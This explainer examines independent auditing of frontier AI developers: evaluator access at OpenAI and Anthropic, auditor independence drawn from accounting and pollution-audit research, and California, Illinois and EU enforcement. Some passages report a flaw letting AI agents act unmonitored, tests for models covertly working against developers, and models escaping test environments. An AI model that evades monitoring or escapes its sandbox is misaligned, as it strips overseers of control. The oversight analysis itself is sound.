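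Outside researchers with access to internal code found faults that tests of a finished model could easily have missed. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI to examine the system that monitors its AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they worked under escort, on OpenAI devices that never left the building, with access to code, documents and some technical staff. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let an agent take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting its working safeguards, but the researchers have not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary.

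Access to records is of limited use if auditors don't have enough time to read them, as the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit had two days on site at first and six in the end. There was so much material that they left much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

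### Evaluators inside the company

Both companies promised in September 2026 to bring evaluators in for longer, with access like an employee's. Anthropic has come closer to doing so. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the team has six people, with company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR is the only evaluator at the highest of three access levels. Others, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrower reviews.

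METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR was free to disclose the redactions and listed what it could and couldn't discuss. Readers must take a good deal on trust, but they can see how much from this list. Even with access to the redacted evidence, researchers at both organisations remained uncertain how to weigh it, and much of it had several plausible interpretations.

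OpenAI announced its own arrangements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. They divide the work among four organisations:

- Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months, checking whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.
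- Transluce, a research lab, has six weeks on site to examine OpenAI's internal alignment tests.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will analyse them during training.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive "based on what each evaluation needs". The list includes source code, unfinished versions of models, training data and monitoring systems. This is far more access than evaluators had in 2025.

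OpenAI's outside assessors still see less than its employees do. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

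Apollo's terms, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also bar Apollo from publishing information it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This restriction is somewhat reasonable, since employees can be mistaken. The rule on approved staff is harder to defend, because the company may not want to approve the employee who has the most to tell an auditor.

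Apollo's four months meet the length required for AAL-2 on the assurance scale, but its scope is one set of questions and OpenAI controls its interviews. METR's position at Anthropic looks broader, though six people may still be too few. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that such a team will spend most of its capacity keeping up with what it receives and will leave a good deal unread. The Hugging Face investigation suggests his concern is justified.

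### The developers' case for limits

Security is the most serious reason to restrict access. A version of Corvid 4 that never refuses would be valuable to a criminal, and every evaluator with a key to it is another target. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys in 2026 and later probed its systems. The key worked only for public models, and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Even grey-box access carries some risk, because a model's word probabilities can help someone work out its size and design.

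Charnock and colleagues reply that deep access doesn't require a developer to hand over the model. Evaluators can use special tools while the model stays on the developer's servers, through temporary accounts that record every file they open. The pilot at OpenAI supports them, since two researchers who worked under escort and took no devices home still found serious flaws. Newer techniques may eventually let an evaluator run private tests on a private model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Brundage and colleagues cite a trial by Anthropic and UK AISI, but testing so far has covered only small models that aren't in commercial use.

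Commercial secrets are harder to protect. An evaluator who works at several companies may carry ideas between them without meaning to, even under a confidentiality agreement. Cooling-off periods before an evaluator joins a rival would help, as would showing the most sensitive material to only part of the team. Developers have a reasonable case for controlling what information leaves the company, but a much weaker one for controlling what the auditor looks at while there. Limits on what the auditor looks at, such as lists of approved staff, also do more harm to an audit.

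OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only two months after GPT-6 Astra. If a evaluation of twenty business days could start only when a model was finished, it would take up about half of such an interval. Much of the work can start earlier, on unfinished versions, as long as the evaluator checks at the end that the final model hasn't changed in ways that matter. Evaluators who already work inside the company would lose less time getting started.

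The Illinois audit avoids the problem because it is yearly and doesn't hold up any release, but its findings can go out of date quickly. A developer that releases a model every two months will release about six between audits, and an auditor who arrives in January may spend weeks on the records of a model that customers have stopped using. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically once their assumptions no longer hold, and they want a fresh review after a major release or a serious incident, but the Illinois Act requires neither.

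## Who chooses and pays the auditor, and does that change the findings?

An auditor with full access to Corvid's logs may discover that the company skipped a test it had promised in its framework. The public learns of this only if the auditor reports it, and an auditor that Corvid chose, pays and may hire again next year has a reason not to.

### Finding a breach and reporting it

In *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981), the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo defined audit quality as the market's estimate of the probability that an auditor will both discover a breach in a client's accounting system and report it. That probability is the chance of finding a breach multiplied by the chance of reporting it once found.

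Suppose Corvid's auditor has an 80 percent chance of noticing the skipped test and, if it does, a 50 percent chance of reporting it. The quality of the audit is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Hiring an auditor who never misses anything but is no more likely to report it would raise the figure only to 0.5, because quality can't exceed the chance of reporting. An auditor with the original skill who reports 90 percent of the breaches it notices would reach 0.72.

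How reliably an auditor reports breaches affects how much a clean audit should reassure anyone. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that Corvid broke its framework. If neither auditor invents breaches, then by Bayes' rule a clean report from the first auditor lowers that chance to about 13 percent, and one from the auditor who usually reports breaches lowers it to about 6.5 percent.

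DeAngelo went on to argue that large auditors depend less on any one client. The first audit of a company costs a lot because the auditor has to learn how the company works. Later audits are cheaper, so the auditor profits from keeping the client and has a reason to give in if the client threatens to leave. An auditor with three equal clients loses a third of its business if one leaves over an unwelcome finding. With 100 equal clients, it would lose only 1 percent, but it may lose much of the other 99 percent if those clients learn that it hid such a finding.

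Most specialist AI evaluators are closer to the second case. But being large doesn't guarantee an auditor's independence. Enron brought in a small part of Arthur Andersen's revenue, but it was a very large client for the Houston partners who handled its account.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether payment changes findings comes from pollution control. The Indian state of Gujarat required certain factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid an outside auditor, who measured its emissions and sent the results to the state's pollution regulator.

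Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to new rules for two years. The other plants kept hiring their own auditors.

The new rules changed several things at once. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant. Auditors received a flat fee, set in advance, from a common pool, so a plant could neither choose its auditor nor withhold payment. Independent technical staff then repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to these repeat measurements.

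Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. Re-checks found that 59 percent did. Even if every breach the auditors reported was real, they reported only about one in eight of the plants over the limit. Their readings clustered just below the legal limit, where a plant looks compliant but not suspiciously clean.

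Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to report a reading as compliant when it wasn't. In response, the plants cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely emissions vary between plants). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from accurate reporting.

Some auditors worked under both sets of rules during the same period. They reported more truthfully at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

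The results also complicate DeAngelo's formula. Measuring chimney emissions is routine work, so the auditors presumably could have found nearly every breach. But an auditor who expects to write down an acceptable number anyway has little reason to take the measurement. Dependence on the client can lower the chance of finding a breach as well as the chance of reporting it. If it did so for Corvid's auditor, the chance of noticing the skipped test would fall below 80 percent.

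### What carries over to AI

The finding about auditors' motives probably applies to AI too. The incentive to please whoever pays is not specific to pollution audits, and an AI auditor who wants next year's contract is in much the same position as the auditor in Gujarat. The pool would also be easy to fund. Six developers could each contribute $1 million a year, which would be a negligible expense for them.

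The re-checks are harder to copy in AI audits. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same pollutant at the same chimney and compare the readings. A second AI auditor could check whether Corvid ran its virology test before the release date, or run the 300 questions again. But if the first auditor concluded that Corvid had "substantially complied" with a vague framework, a second could honestly conclude the opposite, and nobody could show that either had lied. Re-checks deter false reports only where there is a fact to check, so precise frameworks make both developers and auditors easier to supervise.

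Random assignment also works best with many auditors and many clients. Suppose there are six large developers and only five organisations able to audit them properly. Two of the five helped design Corvid's safety tests and would be judging their own work, so Corvid's auditor comes from the other three. If one of those three is much more lenient than the others, everyone knows it, and Corvid has a one-in-three chance of getting it each year. That is still better than letting Corvid choose, because it would then be much more likely to end up with the lenient one. But auditors in such a small group can't have much anonymity, and a developer that expects to see the same three for years can still make their work pleasant or unpleasant.

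A factory also can't do much to stop someone measuring its smoke, whereas an AI auditor needs documents, accounts and interviews, which the developer can supply quickly or slowly. Corvid could still delay an audit this way if it lost the power to choose its auditor.

The experiment can't show which change did the most good, because the researchers introduced random assignment, payment from a shared pool and re-checks together. A state that adopted only the shared pool might not see false reports fall by 80 percent.

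### Rating agencies before 2008

Credit rating agencies are a common example of what can go wrong when clients choose who evaluates them. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid agencies to rate how likely the securities were to lose money. The policy analyst Keller Scholl writes in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that if an agency's analyst thought a security didn't deserve the top rating, AAA, the bank could take it to a more accommodating competitor. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created, found in 2011 that 83 percent of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated AAA in 2006 were eventually downgraded.

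The agencies' models also contributed, because they underestimated how far house prices could fall across the whole country at once. That was a failure to find the problem rather than to report it. An older episode isolates the effect of payment better. In the early 1970s Moody's already charged the companies that issued bonds, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's until 1974, when it began to charge issuers as well. Its ratings then rose to match those of Moody's, and they rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, such as those that would bring in larger fees. This wasn't a randomised experiment, but its results are consistent with those from Gujarat.

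Letting a developer choose its auditor can distort the findings even if every auditor is honest. Suppose Corvid's framework is a borderline case, and each of five auditors, judging independently, has a 50 percent chance of finding it adequate. If the state picks one at random, Corvid has a 50 percent chance of passing. If Corvid can ask all five for their likely verdicts before it signs a contract, the chance that at least one would pass it is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97 percent. In practice the auditors' judgements would be correlated, which would lower that figure. A rule against corrupt payments would not prevent this distortion.

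Scholl adds that the agencies had little to fear from being wrong. The penalties came years later and never threatened their survival, while an agency that refused to join the boom would have lost business at once. He makes a similar point about the accountants of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, who were fined $745,000. Brundage and colleagues expect a single moderately deep audit of an AI company to cost more than that, at $1 million or more. A firm that expected no worse than such a fine could profit from concealing a breach, even if it was certain to be caught, as long as it kept the client for one more year.

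### When access matters more than money

Many AI evaluators depend on developers for things other than fees, such as access to models. METR, for instance, has said that it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has used free model access and free computing credits. CalMatters reported that Rif Saurous, a METR staff member, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs so that the labs will want to keep working with them.

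Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California Assembly member who wrote the state's new law on AI auditors, has also heard of evaluators who feel they must be careful because they want companies to "let us back in", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. She asks what they leave out to keep their access and contracts.

These accounts don't show that any evaluator has suppressed a finding. METR has published criticism of companies that gave it access, including its objections to Anthropic's reasoning about sabotage. But the accounts do show a gap in one popular remedy. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common pool, and Anthropic has backed the idea. A pool would remove evaluators' financial dependence on companies, but evaluators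 would still depend on them for access, because Corvid could still decide whom to let in. An evaluator funded entirely by donations may need Corvid's permission more than an accounting firm needs Corvid's fee, since an evaluator that can't examine frontier models has nothing to offer its donors.

Donations can also raise questions about independence. AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, promotes independent audits of frontier developers but does not carry them out. When AVERI launched in January 2026, Fortune reported that the institute's funders included foundations, Fathom (a nonprofit that campaigns for licensed AI auditors) and current and former non-executive employees of frontier AI companies. An employee who donates to an auditing institute may well want stricter audits of their employer, but may also own shares in it. Disclosing donors lets readers take such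 ties into account.

In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators called for standards on these issues in an open letter. Jefferson Public Radio reports that the signers urge advanced AI companies to rely on evaluators who keep full editorial control and who meaningfully disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also suggest that each company give several evaluation groups the same access as its own safety staff.

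The last request may be the most useful. If Corvid has only one evaluator, it can replace a critic with little explanation. If it has four and drops the one that published the harshest report, the other three and the press can see the connection. Two evaluators who examine the same model can also expose each other's omissions, a less expensive version of Gujarat's re-checks. But the letter is not binding, and a company can comply by choosing the evaluators it finds most agreeable.

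*SB 813* (2026), a legislative analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reproduces more specific proposals from a policy framework that Anthropic published in June 2026. Evaluators would have no financial interest in the developer. They would publish a review of the developer's latest risk report, including whether they disagree with its main claims and whether its redactions were appropriate. Developers generally couldn't restrict what evaluators publish, except for confidential information, so evaluators could publish concerns about how the developer behaved during the review. An evaluator could then report that a developer was slow to provide documents or cancelled interviews, but it would still need the developer to invite it back.

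### The rules in Illinois and California

In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays the auditor for the yearly audit, since it must "retain" a third party. To limit the consequences, the Act bars the auditor and the developer from holding financial interests in each other and prohibits tying the auditor's pay to the results. The audit report must also list the people who took part, any conflicts of interest they have, and the auditor's procedures for managing them.

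These rules stop the most blatant arrangements, such as a bonus for a clean report or an auditor that owns shares in Corvid, but they don't address the auditor's hope of being hired again. An auditor paid a flat fee of $1 million, whatever it finds, will still earn $5 million if Corvid renews the contract four times, and Corvid can decide whether to renew after reading the findings.

In September 2026, California became the first state to regulate who may carry out an AI audit, though it doesn't require frontier developers to have one. Under AB 1405, anyone who audits the controls a company needs in order to comply with state AI law will have to register with the state's Government Operations Agency.

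The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars an auditor with any financial, business, employment or other tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, but "reasonable compensation" for the audit does not count as such a tie. Auditors may not judge their own work, so a consultancy that had written Corvid's controls couldn't later audit whether they were adequate. Auditors must also assign people who together have the skills for the job, which addresses the first half of DeAngelo's formula.

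The limits on staff moving between the auditor and Corvid don't cover jobs taken after the audit. An auditor can't assign anyone to the audit who, in the previous 12 months, held a position at Corvid with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. The people doing the audit also may not seek or accept a job at Corvid while they are working on it. An earlier version of the bill would have made them wait 12 months after the audit, but lawmakers removed this requirement. Corvid's lead auditor could therefore sign a favourable report and apply for a job at Corvid a few days later. The prospect of that job could influence the auditor even if they never mentioned it during the audit.

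The requirements for the report's contents are stronger. The auditor must state the audit's scope, results and supporting evidence, state whether the company followed its own safety standards, and suggest remedies for deficiencies where appropriate. The auditor must also disclose the audit's limitations, including anything in scope that the auditor didn't assess and any material gap in evidence or access. If Corvid refused to let its auditor interview the virology team, the auditor would have to report that. However, the report goes to Corvid, and the Act does not require anyone to publish it.

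Licensed accountants can meet the rules on independence and report contents by following their profession's standards, provided the report covers the same subjects. This could bring large accounting firms into a field that badly needs more auditors. In a letter opposing an earlier version of the bill, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent". By DeAngelo's reasoning, a firm with thousands of clients would be hurt less by losing Corvid. But it may know much less about eliciting virology knowledge from a language model. If it found 30 percent of breaches and reported 90 percent of those, its audit quality would be 0.27, below the more dependent specialist's 0.4. The two could work together, with the accounting firm signing the report, but the specialist would then have to persuade the firm that a flaw in the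 virology test matters.

SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on the same day, creates a higher, voluntary tier. The Government Operations Agency will designate some auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks as *independent verification organizations*, or IVOs. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the company under assessment may pay an IVO reasonable market rates, but the payment may not depend on the results. The agency must also consider whether the IVO is free of the company's control. Each IVO reports every year on any funding changes that affect its independence, and a conflict of interest is one of the grounds for revoking its designation.

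The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) requires the agency to publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and open the registry by 1 December 2027, instead of in 2028 and 2029 as the two laws allowed. A law firm's summary on Mondaq gives both 2027 dates as the registry deadline, but the May date applies only to the criteria. The order does not change AB 1405's ban on audits by unregistered auditors, which starts on 1 January 2029. An auditor could therefore work in California without registering throughout 2028, the year the first Illinois audits begin.

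### Should verifiers compete for clients?

SB 813 is a reduced version of a proposal made in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They proposed that governments should decide what outcomes they want from AI companies and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to buy the services of one of these regulators. The government would supervise the regulators and could take away their licences. Officials often lack the expertise to write good technical rules and can't revise them quickly, while companies that regulate themselves are accountable to nobody. Private regulators competing for business would have a reason to invent better and cheaper ways to test models.

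Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, supports a similar plan that companies can choose to join. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that licensed verifiers would insulate technical facts from the coercive choices that belong to politics. Developers that join would gain some protection from lawsuits, as they would have under early versions of SB 813. One version would have had courts presume that a developer took reasonable care if a licensed body had certified its model, unless the injured person could prove otherwise. The enacted law only makes an audit under an approved standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case.

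Scholl thinks the plan would recreate the rating agencies, which the government also certified but which still competed to please their clients. A verifier in such a market does best by applying the least demanding rules the government allows and offering speed and low cost. House buyers usually want a strict fire inspection because a fire could hurt them. Most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people other than the model's buyers, so those buyers may take light checking as a sign that the developer put features first. Scholl also objects that Fathom left out a useful part of Hadfield and Clark's design, which lets a private regulator impose meaningful penalties on a company without giving up its own fees.

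The dispute is about what verifiers would compete on. If clients choose them and can't easily tell good testing from bad, or don't care, competition will reward speed and leniency. It could reward accuracy if someone measured it and gave the most accurate verifiers more work. Supporters of the market rely on the government to do this by supervising outcomes. For ordinary harms, such as a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, a regulator could count complaints and compare verifiers within a year or two. For the harms in the frontier laws, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people, there may be no outcomes to count for many years, and during that time a verifier that passed every model without examining it could have a perfect record.

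Assigning verifiers at random would stop companies from shopping around, but Scholl argues that it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to produce better tests. A state could keep verifiers competing by assigning more companies to those that do well on checks. It could plant a known fault in a set of records, or have a second team repeat a sample of each verifier's work. Gujarat tried something similar in its second year, when it paid auditors more for accurate readings. Verifiers would then compete for the state's approval instead of Corvid's. The state would need experts to judge the verifiers' work, and the market was meant to get around a shortage of such experts, but checking a sample takes fewer of them than testing every model.

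The discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would keep the developer as the customer. A federal centre would license IVOs, and each large developer would hire one to check its compliance and the adequacy of its safety framework twice a year. The centre would review the findings, refer problems to the Attorney General and discipline IVOs that broke the rules. It would have far more information than the rating agencies' supervisors had, but Corvid could still pick the IVO it liked best.

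### California's proposal to assign auditors

Governor Newsom's executive order also asked for advice on stronger laws, and in November 2026 the state published a report, "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond". Hadfield was one of four outside experts who advised on it, according to Random Lengths News. The report recommends that California set baseline safety standards and require independent testing of models during training and before and after release.

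Its proposals on auditors go well beyond SB 813. CalMatters reports that the state would license auditors and could revoke the licences of any that lack enough independence or technical skill. The report also advises the state to consider assigning auditors to companies itself. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed auditors would have to give state regulators their unredacted findings. Illinois officials can also access audit reports, but with the developer's redactions.

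| Rules | Who chooses the auditor | How the auditor gets paid | Main protection against pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Drawn at random | Flat fee from a common pool; extra for accuracy in the second year | Re-checks of a random sample |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | By the developer, whatever the result | No financial interests in each other; conflicts listed in the report |
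| California AB 1405 | The audited company | "Reasonable compensation" | No impairing ties; limits on staff who change jobs; removal from the registry |
| California SB 813 | The assessed company, if it wants an IVO | By the company at market rates, whatever the result | Yearly disclosure of funding changes; loss of designation |
| California's November 2026 proposals | Possibly the state | Companies pay fees, with a surcharge to fund public computing | Loss of licence; unredacted findings go to the state |

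Assigning auditors would address the pressure that METR's staff member described, and would do so more directly than any rule now in force, because an auditor would no longer depend on Corvid to rehire it. It would also stop Corvid from approaching five auditors and hiring the most lenient. A licence that the state can revoke deters poor work only if the state can detect it, as Gujarat did by sending a second team.

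Having the state assign auditors also has drawbacks. A random draw could send experts in cyberattacks to judge a virology test, so the state would need to draw from those qualified in each subject. For some subjects there may be only one or two. The state also has a stake in the findings, because many of the largest developers have their headquarters in California and pay taxes there. A governor who wanted to protect them could assign lenient auditors more discreetly than the companies could hire them. A published list of qualified auditors and a public draw would make that harder.

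The recommendations have no legal force unless the legislature acts on them. Lawmakers can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December 2026. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and on the power to shut down dangerous models, two other parts of the report. He doesn't mention who should choose the auditors in the statement CalMatters quotes.

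## How do regulators tell real testing from box-ticking?

Whoever chooses the auditor, officials still have to decide how far to believe the reports they receive. Their checks can range from confirming that a document exists, which takes minutes, to testing the model themselves, which takes weeks. Quick checks catch developers who did nothing, but it takes much more work to catch one that ran a useless test and described it correctly.

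### Two reports with the same result

Suppose Corvid and a competitor, Heron, each file a 90-page safety report on a new model. Both report that the model answered 30 percent of 300 virology questions correctly, while a group of virologists averaged 45 percent. Both conclude that their frameworks don't require filters. However, Corvid tried hard to raise its model's score and couldn't, while Heron got higher scores and left them out of its report.

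An official begins by *checking that the reports exist*. A simple program could do this, but it catches only companies that filed nothing.

*Comparing the reports with the required contents* might take a day per report. It catches missing topics and conflicts between a company's promises and its releases, and outsiders can do it too. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had compared OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex with the company's safety framework. The group alleged that the model had reached the framework's "high" level of cybersecurity risk, and that OpenAI had breached California's SB 53 by releasing it without the safeguards against misbehaviour required at that level. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". The Midas Project needed no inside access to raise the issue, but the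 dispute was about the framework's wording, not how well OpenAI had tested the model. Corvid and Heron have covered every topic without contradicting themselves, so both pass.

The difference between them appears when the regulator *asks for the records behind the reports*.

| Record | Corvid | Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Test plan | Saved a week before the first run; gives the tools, the number of attempts and the score that would call for filters | Saved two days after the last run |
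| All runs, including failed ones | Eleven complete runs, scoring 22 to 30 percent, and two that crashed; the report gives the highest score | Four runs, scoring 30, 44, 46 and 47 percent; the report gives the lowest |
| Elicitation log | Three weeks of different prompts and tools, until the score stopped rising | One afternoon; the run that scored 30 percent had no search tool, although Heron sells the model with one |
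| Changes made because of a finding | Testers got one dangerous step out of the model through role-play; Corvid delayed the release by nine days, retrained the model and tested it again | None |

The list of runs is the most damaging evidence against Heron, because it shows that the company knew of scores close to the virologists'. The late test plan matters because a developer that has already seen its results can choose a pass mark to suit them. The lack of changes proves little by itself, since testers may find nothing to fix in a safe model. It would be more suspicious if Heron's tests had led to no changes in ten releases.

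Drafts can also help regulators tell real testing from box-ticking. The law firm Orrick (2024) notes that the European Commission's document requests in competition cases can cover hundreds of thousands of documents, including drafts, which the Commission thinks can reveal a company's "true intentions". For example, Heron would struggle to explain an early draft of its report that gave the score as 47 percent.

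This method can require weeks of expert reading, and it relies on the developer to hand over everything relevant. Heron could also backdate its test plan, but it would find it harder to fake the records that testing leaves behind, such as bills for computing time, automatic version histories and emails to outside contractors.

*Interviewing staff* takes a few days and can reveal decisions that nobody wrote down. An official could ask two Heron engineers, separately, why the company ran the test four times. The answers are more useful if the official can compel them. In Europe, according to Mondaq, the AI Office can interview people and inspect premises when it supervises certain AI systems that a company has built on its own model. But Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, which cover the models themselves, provide for requests, dialogue and access to the model, and don't mention interviews or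 inspections.

*Repeating a test* can take days, and the regulator needs the original questions and the same version of the model. Repeating the test would catch a developer that had invented its score or tested a different model from the one it sells, but it wouldn't catch Heron. Without a search tool, Heron's model would again score about 30 percent, and the repeat would seem to confirm the report.

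*Running a new test* would catch Heron. If officials gave the model a search tool and it scored 46 percent, the 16-point gap from the published score would be about four times its standard error, far too large to attribute to chance. This check also takes the most staff time. Suppose eight developers each release six models a year, and four officials spend 20 working days testing each one. That is 3,840 working days a year, or about 17 full-time staff.

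*Comparing the report with later incidents* takes less effort, because the incident shows officials where to look. If Heron's customers start getting expert help with viruses, the regulator knows which test to ask about. But by then somebody may have been hurt. An incident also doesn't prove that the testing was careless, since even good tests miss some dangers.

### The AI Office's first requests

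The AI Office's power to demand records took effect on 2 August 2026. The Office first used it on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but that is too late, because Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had said by 26 August that they went out that week, as reported in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen wrote the following weekend, which AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) mentions.

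Some accounts also treat two separate sets of questions as one. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules, many because they had not published a summary of their training data. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that these companies were in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission sent the safety questions to developers it did not name, including some with the most advanced models. Virkkunen told Euractiv that not every provider received a request, because the Commission had been in close contact with some for months.

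The Commission asked how developers stop people or AI from stealing their models, how they monitor models after release, how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with outside safety recommendations. The question about recommendations is the hardest to answer with boilerplate. Corvid could cite its nine-day delay and the retraining that followed, but Heron would have no example to give.

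The questions Virkkunen described were mostly about procedures. She did not mention elicitation logs or failed runs, although the AI Office could ask for both.

### From a request to a fine

The AI Office prefers to start with technical compliance dialogues rather than formal requests. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these dialogues a "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where they are not enough.

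Under *Article 91*, the European Commission may ask model providers for the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The August letters were titled "Simple request for information", but providers have to answer them. Euractiv reports that if a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second, and can fine the company if it ignores that one too.

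If a developer's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model itself. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. Even if the answers are complete, it can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel.

In July 2026, the European Commission set out the access it can demand for these tests in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). It can ask for source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. That is more than most outside evaluators received in 2025. The Commission can also make the developer turn off any logging of what the testers do, so that Heron couldn't collect the test questions and train its next model on them.

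The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing. It must consider any contracts they have had with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. This could complicate appointing evaluators such as Apollo Research, who know the most about frontier models partly because they work with the developers.

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose it for an intentional or negligent breach of the rules, for a misleading answer or for refusing access to a model. It must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. In urgent cases, it can order a provider to keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings.

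If Heron hands over all four runs, the AI Office can ask why it published the lowest score. But if it hands over one and claims there were no others, the Commission can fine it for giving a misleading answer, without having to prove that the virology test was poor.

The AI Office may not have enough people to use these powers often. Agence Europe reported before enforcement began that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The testing programme described above, with 17 full-time people, would take more than two-fifths of those 40. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the nonprofit Pour Demain to have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

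Pour Demain also helped write an open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Its signers argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. The Act already gives the Commission the legal power to do this, so the Commission mainly lacks people and equipment.

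### The November questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

On Friday 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about the models that had escaped from test environments. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that both companies had filed incident reports, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that developers sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

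A developer can't report incidents it hasn't found, which limits what any request for records can achieve. Anthropic found its own break-ins only after searching its transcripts, and its first search missed one. If the AI Office had asked for a list of incidents a month earlier, Anthropic could have sent an honest answer that left them all out.

The Commission asked how many incidents had happened and where they had affected the EU. Uuk reports that it also asked how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and their security and safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission was now asking named companies what they had changed because of findings about known events, which is much harder to answer vaguely than a general question about procedures.

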